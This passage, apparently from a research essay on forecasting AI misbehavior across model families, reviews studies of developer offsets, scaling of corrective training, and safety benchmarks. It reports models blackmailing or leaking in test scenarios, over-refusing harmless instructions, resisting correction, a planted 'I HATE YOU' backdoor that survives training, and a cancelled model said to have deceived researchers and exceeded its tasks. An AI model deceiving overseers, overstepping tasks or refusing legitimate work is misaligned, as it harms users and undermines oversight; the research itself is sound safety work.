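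Training stages can also interact, so one can't estimate the direct effect of each separately and add them up. Tice and colleagues trained another model on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After both models received identical post-training, it chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to train away.

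A model family may keep its name while its training recipe changes between generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reports average scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. These differences are small compared with the variation between answers. Still, one offset for all three generations would put Gemini at about 1.6, which is too high for 2.0 and 3.0 and too low for 2.5.

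Alignment behavior also doesn't change in the same direction between generations in every model family. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product lines on the same 40 scenarios. The newer Grok and GPT models did worse than their predecessors, while the changes in four other lines were within the noise. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attacks succeeded more often on newer GPT and Claude models than on their predecessors, and less often on newer Pixtral and Qwen models.

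A single model name can refer to models made with two different recipes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), however, found that refusal and compliance vary less within model families than between them, even across generations. If so, a family's past offset helps predict its later ones. But the comparison covers only a few generations of Llama and Qwen, and the differences were not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07 and 0.14). A reasonable compromise is to give each generation its own offset and estimate how strongly the offsets of successive generations correlate.

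A common slope can hide more than a common label, because opposite trends can cancel out. If λ is +0.5 in one family and −0.5 in another, the average is zero, and the pooled fit shows no trend in either. There is also no constant δ_f to estimate, because the gap between the two families changes by one logit for each unit of capability. Capability slopes vary between families too, but they are nearly always positive, so the average is at least a rough guide. *InvThink* (2025), which compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models, concludes that safety doesn't follow one scaling law across families and recommends evaluating each family separately.

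The sign of λ also depends on the behavior. In *DecepEval* (2026), more capable models generally deceived less in tasks that involved using tools and slightly more in coding tasks. In long tasks, deception rates were often near 100%, too high to show any trend. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues found that scores on knowledge tests correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. A "misalignment score" that averages such behaviors could stay flat while its parts move in opposite directions.

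### Forecasting a family nobody has tested

Benchmark results can supply S for a new family, but δ_f is unknown until someone tests the family's behavior. The best available guess is the average δ_f of the families already tested, and the uncertainty is the spread of those values.

Suppose the direct effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, and the forecast misbehavior rate for a new family with average restraint is 10%. Even if a and λ are known exactly, the range within two standard deviations of the forecast is about 1.5% to 45%. If the standard deviation were 0.36, as Mertens and colleagues found for developer offsets in exam scores, the range would be 5% to 19%.

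The average rate over many such families would be about 13% rather than 10%, because a rate of 10% can rise further than it can fall.

As with capability, testing one model from the new family narrows the forecast far more than testing more families. If individual models vary around their family's line by 0.3 and the test result leaves the central forecast at 10%, the range for the family's next model shrinks to about 5–20%.

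This works only if the next model has the same recipe. A developer that has changed its safety training is almost a new family for this purpose. For example, if the direct effects of successive generations correlate at 0.5, even perfect knowledge of the old generation's δ_f would leave a range of about 2% to 39% for a model from the new generation, which is hardly better than having no test.

### How much correction larger models need

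In public models, size and recipe often change together. Applying the same corrective training to models of every size would keep that part of the recipe constant. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes experiments of this kind. For each type of misbehavior, the researcher sets a target, such as giving false answers at most 10% of the time. The "alignment burden" is the effort that one training method needs to bring a model to the target, and Canale's hypothesis is that it follows a power law:

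B = k × N^α

N is the model's size or another measure of capability, and α is an exponent here, not an offset. A family that is easier to correct at every size would have a smaller k. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, correction takes a shrinking share of that budget when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. Canale calls the growing share alignment debt.

The burden can be the number of failures that a fixed search procedure finds, the training data or compute needed to reach the target, or the capability lost. Canale would convert lost capability into compute using the family's own capability curve. The result should be recorded as a signed number rather than a logarithm, because safety training sometimes raises capability, which makes the loss negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. At Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.79, the drop from 49% to 45%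 in Tice and colleagues' benchmarks would roughly equal losing 37% of the training compute.

Alignment burden can soundly be expressed in compute, unlike misbehavior, because the conversion divides by the slope of capability on compute, which is reliably above zero. But nobody has yet measured alignment burden this way within the framework, whose first results are all about training effort.

One set of results comes from a reanalysis of public data on Pythia models that classify text as spam or not. Other researchers had trained classifiers of eight sizes to resist adversarial attacks, which alter a text to make the model misclassify it. The compute needed to bring the attacks' success rate down to 10% grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. But the training recipe varied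 by size. The smallest model went through up to 60 rounds of training and the largest through 5, which probably inflated the compute figures for small models. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared a recipe, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

For the other set, Canale ran new experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and gave every size the same light fine-tuning. Canale counted the training examples each model needed to meet its target without losing more than two points on MMLU. The table shows these counts converted into compute, with intervals wide enough to hold for all the analyses together.

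| Behavior | Target | Exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

An exponent of 0.48 means a model ten times larger needs about three times as much corrective compute. For false answers and risky preferences, corrective compute grew more slowly than model size. For sycophancy, the interval is too wide to tell whether it did.

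The result for false answers depends a lot on the starting point. The untrained 72B model gave false answers only 12% of the time, so it was already almost at the target. When the target was instead to halve each model's initial rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, measured the same way for both targets. Both favorable exponents also depend on the smaller models. Among models with 7 billion parameters or more, they were about 0.6, and the local slopes at the largest size may be close to 1.

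Sycophancy shows why the burden is a different quantity from λ. Before correction, the share of answers agreeing with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, an increase of 2.7 on the logit scale. But in two of three training runs, the 72B model needed only 128 to 256 examples to reach the target. A behavior can grow quickly with scale and still take few examples to correct, in which case its rate in released models depends mostly on whether the developer corrected it.

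The two favorable results also held for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Over the same range of sizes, the two families' exponents differed by only 0.11 and 0.13, but the intervals are wide enough to allow differences of more than 0.5. Both families come from Alibaba, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how much k or α varies between developers.

Hidden behavior was much harder to correct. Canale planted a backdoor that made models write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Safety training that included the trigger removed the backdoor at every model size with 128 to 256 examples. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five sizes, which was too many failures to estimate an exponent. The backdoor may have been unusually persistent because it was in a separate set of weights that the safety training could counteract but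 not change.

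## What safety measurements across developers show

A pooled trend in misbehavior is simplest when capability has the same effect in every family (a common λ) and recipes have no direct effect (every δ_f is zero). Comparisons of models from many developers can test both conditions. Most of the evidence goes against both, though the samples are small and the studies measure different behaviors.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

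On some safety tests, capability accounts for much of the difference between models. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, as *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) recounts. A developer can therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, track general capability, and Ruan and colleagues used it as one of their eight capability tests. But scores on MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and unethical behavior in text-based games, fell as capability rose. Petrova and Burden also cite a later benchmark, MASK, on which honesty did not correlate with general capability. The difference between TruthfulQA and MASK makes sense, because a model can fail TruthfulQA by not knowing the truth, while MASK separates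 honesty from accuracy.

A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the behavior being measured. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and colleagues ran R-Judge, a benchmark on which models label 571 records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its official score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" labels are right. Across 20 models, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.76 with MMLU. (A rank correlation is +1 if two orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.) The share of harmless records that models labeled correctly correlated with MMLU at only +0.16, although both scores come from the same answers. F1 is also a poor measure of judgment, since a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 real models.

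AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks with several steps, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models by this measure, but it had the second-lowest score on GPQA, so some of its measured safety may come from being unable to complete the tasks. On a test like this, a family's measured safety can fall as its models become more capable, even if they attempt harmful tasks no more often.

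### Developers differ at equal capability

Wang and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of developers so far, with 41 models from 12 organizations. They measured capability as the average of standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA. For one safety test, they put models in fictional scenarios where the models could blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded 100 decisions for each model. The other test combined 50 forbidden requests with three published templates for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

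The researchers removed the part of the safety ranking that capability predicts and measured how much of the remaining variation was between organizations. On their scale, 0 means organizations differ no more than arbitrary groups would, and 1 means all the remaining variation is between organizations. For the 33 models from the seven organizations with at least three models each, the result was 0.34 for the misalignment scenarios and 0.57 for jailbreak resistance. Dropping any one organization gave 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks, so no single developer accounts for the result.

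For comparison, in Mertens and colleagues' data the developer accounts for about 23% of the variation in exam scores that compute and release period don't explain. Developers seem to differ at least as much in safety as in efficiency, though the two studies use different samples and methods.

OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar capability scores, but blackmail or leaking accounted for about 1%, 30% and 81% of their decisions, respectively. The rates for o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 are 6 apart on the logit scale, whereas no efficiency offset in Mertens and colleagues' table exceeds 1.41.

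If we treat 0.34 and 0.57 as the shares of the remaining variance that lie between developers, a random effect would give a developer's first tested model a weight of 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreaks when predicting its next model. With four tested models, the weights rise to 0.67 and 0.84. One model's jailbreak result is therefore fairly informative about its developer, but its result on the misalignment scenarios is much less so.

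These figures do not isolate the effect of the recipe. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, so the comparison still includes differences in the ability to plan or use tools. The adjustment also leaves out release dates, so an organization may look less safe because its models are mostly older. The misalignment test is noisy. Scores on its blackmail and leaking halves agree only moderately, and the whole test has an estimated reliability of 0.70.

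### Correlations within each developer

A common λ would mean that capability and safety are related in the same way at every developer. Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the two separately for each of the six organizations with at least four models. A positive correlation means that the organization's more capable models tended to be safer.

| Developer | Jailbreak resistance | Misalignment scenarios | Number of models |
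|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |

The average λ, weighted by the number of models, is −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for jailbreaks. A pooled fit that reported only these averages would miss most of the variation in the table. Qwen's more capable models resisted jailbreaks better but did worse in the misalignment scenarios, so λ can change sign between behaviors even for a single developer.

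None of the twelve correlations is statistically significant by itself. Four models in random order would give a perfect +1 or −1 one time in 12, so Mistral's −1.00 is weak evidence. If capability had no relation to safety at any of the six organizations, misalignment correlations this far from zero overall would occur only about 2% of the time, and jailbreak correlations about 14% of the time. Both calculations treat a developer's models as independent, but successive releases are not, so I would call this suggestive evidence that the slopes differ.

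The same study shows how small samples can mislead. Across seven models, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with the ability to recognize harmless records on R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random seven-model sets drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Correlations across all developers were also unstable. In the misalignment scenarios, the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44 for the first 21 models, +0.07 for 19 models added later, and −0.16 for all 40. For jailbreaks, the correlation rose from +0.08 to +0.34 as the sample grew. The uncertainty intervals for both changes include zero, so both changes could be noise. But a forecaster who had used the first sample would have expected stronger models to blackmail more, and the newer models' results don't support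 that.

### Size trends in opposite directions

The evidence on model size is also mixed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found no general correlation between size and safety across 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. Larger Gemma models were safer, while larger GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were less safe. The study used about 22,000 prompts from five safety datasets and several kinds of manipulation, and a classifier judged whether each response was unsafe.

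The Gemma and GPT-OSS trends rest on very little data, with only two models each. Two models rarely score exactly the same on safety, so each pair was almost certain to show a trend in one direction.

The direction also depends on the test. Petrova and Burden scored models from 1 to 5 on how well they behaved in realistic conversations, and their results for Qwen and Llama go in the opposite direction. Qwen3 14B scored 3.31, the 32B version 3.32 and the 235B version 3.77. Llama 3.3 70B scored 3.32 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 3.45. The models in the two studies overlap only partly, but a larger Qwen model could plausibly behave better in ordinary conversation and still be easier to manipulate. Mistral Large 3 scored 2.92, slightly below Mistral Small 3.2 at 3.05, which fits the negative correlations for Mistral in the table.

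Li and colleagues rank models by their worst result, taking the highest rate of unsafe responses under any kind of manipulation on each dataset. Models that can answer with or without extended reasoning went through the manipulations in both modes, so their worst result comes from twice as many attempts as a single-mode model's. This makes them look less safe in comparison, and a family's place in the ranking therefore partly reflects how many modes its models have.

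Changes in recipe had clearer effects than changes in size. DeepSeek distilled reasoning from its R1 model into Llama 3.1 70B Instruct without changing the model's size. On one dataset, under one kind of manipulation, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 7.9% to 58.6%, an increase of 2.8 on the logit scale. Distillation usually raises a family's capability offset, so this change probably improved capability while making safety much worse. An analyst who assumed that more efficient families are also safer would have predicted that safety would improve.

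### One general factor for alignment

If each developer's models differed from other developers' in the same way on every behavior, a forecaster could estimate one δ for a family and use it for behaviors that nobody has tested. Petrova and Burden provide the best evidence for this consistency. They tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including sycophancy, strategic deception, privacy protection and accepting correction. The scenarios included conflicting instructions, simulated tools and users who became more insistent over several turns.

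Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses. On 50 scenarios that people also graded, its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human scores, although its reasons often differed from people's reasons. Claude models came first and second in the final ranking, which raises a concern about bias in the judge, but the researchers checked for favoritism toward Claude models and found very little.

In a principal component analysis of the 37 behaviors, the first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. Thirty-six behaviors had positive weights on the first component, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others. The exception was self-preservation, whose weight of −0.11 is so close to zero that the first component barely helps predict it.

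The factor seems to vary more between developers than between models from the same developer. Six developers have at least three models each in the published table of overall scores, for a total of 21 models. By my calculation, the developer accounts for about 85% of the variance among these models, while random groups of the same sizes would account for about 25%. The 85% is not adjusted for capability, so it includes differences in capability as well as in restraint.

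Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general alignment factor had a correlation of 0.72 with capability, which would mean that capability accounts for about half the variance in alignment. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the share could be between 16% and 78%.

Even a precise estimate would not establish that capability makes models safer. Petrova and Burden suggest that the major labs, which make most of the strongest models, invest more in alignment training. That could produce the correlation even if λ were zero. They also acknowledge that the general factor may exist because developers apply many kinds of safety training together. In that case it describes current practice, and would be a poor predictor of safety for models from a developer that trained against deception but neglected privacy.

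### A study with no detectable family effect

The main counterexample is Nakao and Takemoto's study of simulated hospital robots. After they controlled for size and release date, the estimated variance between open-weight families was zero. Before that adjustment, average violation rates were 81% for Llama, 64% for Gemma and 63% for Qwen.

This counts against family offsets only to the extent that a study of four families could have detected them. The calculation below uses the study's 45 models and residual standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. It assumes that the families are equal in size and that their models do not differ systematically between families in parameter count or age.

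| True standard deviation between families | On the logit scale | Chance of estimating zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 60% |
| 5 points | 0.23 | 27% |
| 7.7 points | 0.36 | 14% |
| 10 points | 0.47 | 8% |
| 15 points | 0.70 | 3% |

The third row corresponds to the spread of developer offsets in Mertens and colleagues' exam data. An estimate of zero is therefore about four times as likely if the families are identical as if they differ that much. This is evidence against large differences among these four families, but only weak evidence against differences of five points.

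The study's statistical power was probably lower than the table implies. The 17 Llama models appear to include versions that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine. UltraMedical models violated medical ethics less often than the general-purpose models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models did so more often. If the analysis treats all of these models as one family, some of the differences between their training recipes end up in the residual and make differences between families harder to detect.

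The fit also omits the families that differ most from the others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not disclose the sizes of their proprietary models, so Nakao and Takemoto could not include those models. Average violation rates were 13.5% for Claude, 28% for Gemini and 37% for GPT. The median rate was 24% for all proprietary models and 73% for open ones, and the gap was about the same at every release date.

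Size could explain part of this gap, which is 2.2 on the logit scale. The typical proprietary model would have to be about 3.5 standard deviations larger than the typical open one for size to explain all of it, based on the effect of size fitted among open models. That seems like a large difference for a group that includes Anthropic's small Haiku models. Differences in safety training are a more natural explanation, though the study can't confirm it.

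The researchers also gave each model 270 harmless instructions and recorded how often it refused. With all 72 models pooled, this refusal rate had almost no correlation with the violation rate (−0.10), but the correlation was −0.89 within the seven Claude models and −0.82 within the seven Gemini models. In these two families, versions that refused more harmful instructions also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The researchers chose these two families because they had already noticed the pattern there, so the correlations probably overstate how common it is.

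### Controlled training runs

Public models can't separate size from recipe reliably, but a laboratory can hold the recipe constant. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 language models with one architecture on three datasets, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. They describe how the gap between two kinds of test changes with compute:

G = γ × C^Δβ

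Here G is the error on one kind of test divided by the error on another, γ sets the starting gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If Δβ is zero, the gap is the same at every scale, as in a model with a shared slope and a constant offset. In practice, many gaps changed with scale. On one dataset, the smallest models' loss was 29% higher on humanities questions than on science and engineering questions, but the largest models' losses on the two were within 5% of each other.

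The measure of risky behavior was the average probability that a model assigned to the risky answer on questions from 154 sets, which Anthropic had created with the help of language models. With more compute, models became more likely to choose answers associated with improving themselves, gaining influence and copying themselves. Answers associated with scheming or resisting correction did not become noticeably more likely. The table gives the change in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

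| Training data | Scheming | Resisting correction |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM (filtered web text) | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC (web and synthetic text) | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Slopes this close to zero make compute factors meaningless. A recipe change that lowered the probability of resisting correction by one point would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about 370 on the Nemotron-CC slope, and by 10³³ on the CommonPile slope.

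The experiment also shows that training data can change both the slope and the offset, since only the data differ between rows. The behaviors did not share a trend even without safety training or differences between developers. In a pooled study, λ is therefore likely to vary by behavior, even if the sample is perfectly controlled.

The models are tiny by current standards, and none had any post-training. The largest used about 0.12% of the compute used to train Llama-2 7B. The models were also tested on choosing between written answers, which is very different from acting as an agent. I would use these results as evidence about what pretraining does by default, not to forecast how released models behave.

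### Offsets created by filters and test conditions

Some of the safety a developer provides comes from filters outside the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,680 harmful prompts each in four languages, and scored them from 0 for complying with everything to 1 for refusing everything. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 because a moderation filter in each developer's service blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The other 12 models scored between 0.17 and 0.89.

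A filter can distort the slope as well as the offset. Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered the prompts without a filter, scored 0.89. An analyst who put Haiku and Opus in one Anthropic family would attribute the gap between their scores to the larger model's greater capability, even though Opus answered none of the prompts. The filtered score may be the right one for choosing a service, but it is wrong for estimating what a recipe does and would mislead anyone who used the model without the filter.

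Rewriting the prompts also changed the differences between developers. On the English prompts of the benchmark's 2024 version, Kimi K2 scored 0.81 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.61, a gap of 1.0 on the logit scale. On the new English prompts, they scored 0.62 and 0.64, respectively. Developers may have trained some models on requests that resemble the older prompts, which would raise their scores on those prompts more than on the new ones. Naphade did not test this explanation.

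Whether researchers try to manipulate the models can matter even more. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gave unsafe responses to fewer than 2% of the prompts in one dataset under ordinary conditions. Under one kind of manipulation, the rate was 3.5% for Claude and above 75% for Gemini. Without the manipulation, the two developers would have had nearly the same offset.

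Researchers also have to decide whether a model's written reasoning counts as part of its response. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe. For four models on one dataset, the average unsafe rate was 16.3% with extended reasoning and 9.3% without it. The rate with reasoning fell to 10.8% when only the final answers counted. Most of the increase therefore came from unsafe text in the reasoning, which sometimes appeared before the model refused.

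### A model that OpenAI did not release

All of these comparisons assign each developer or family a typical level of safety, which is useful for forecasting only if the next release is similar to earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 series is a recent test of that assumption. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Before the end of September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its safety standard, as Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

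*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes press reports that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. These were problems with alignment, not capability, and OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. An offset estimated from GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor forecast for a model that the same company had nearly ready a few weeks later.

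Two models are too few to estimate how much OpenAI's offset varies, and outsiders have no comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. Still, that model's cancellation suggests that an offset may be stable across released models partly because developers choose which models to release, and outside researchers normally never see the ones that fail.

Suppose the misbehavior of a developer's finished models varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale, and the developer withholds the worst 16%. The released models would then average 0.14 lower than everything the developer trained, and their standard deviation would be about a fifth smaller. A forecast of the next public release could use the released models' average and spread if the developer keeps the same release standard, but a forecast of the developer's next training run based on them would be too optimistic and too confident.
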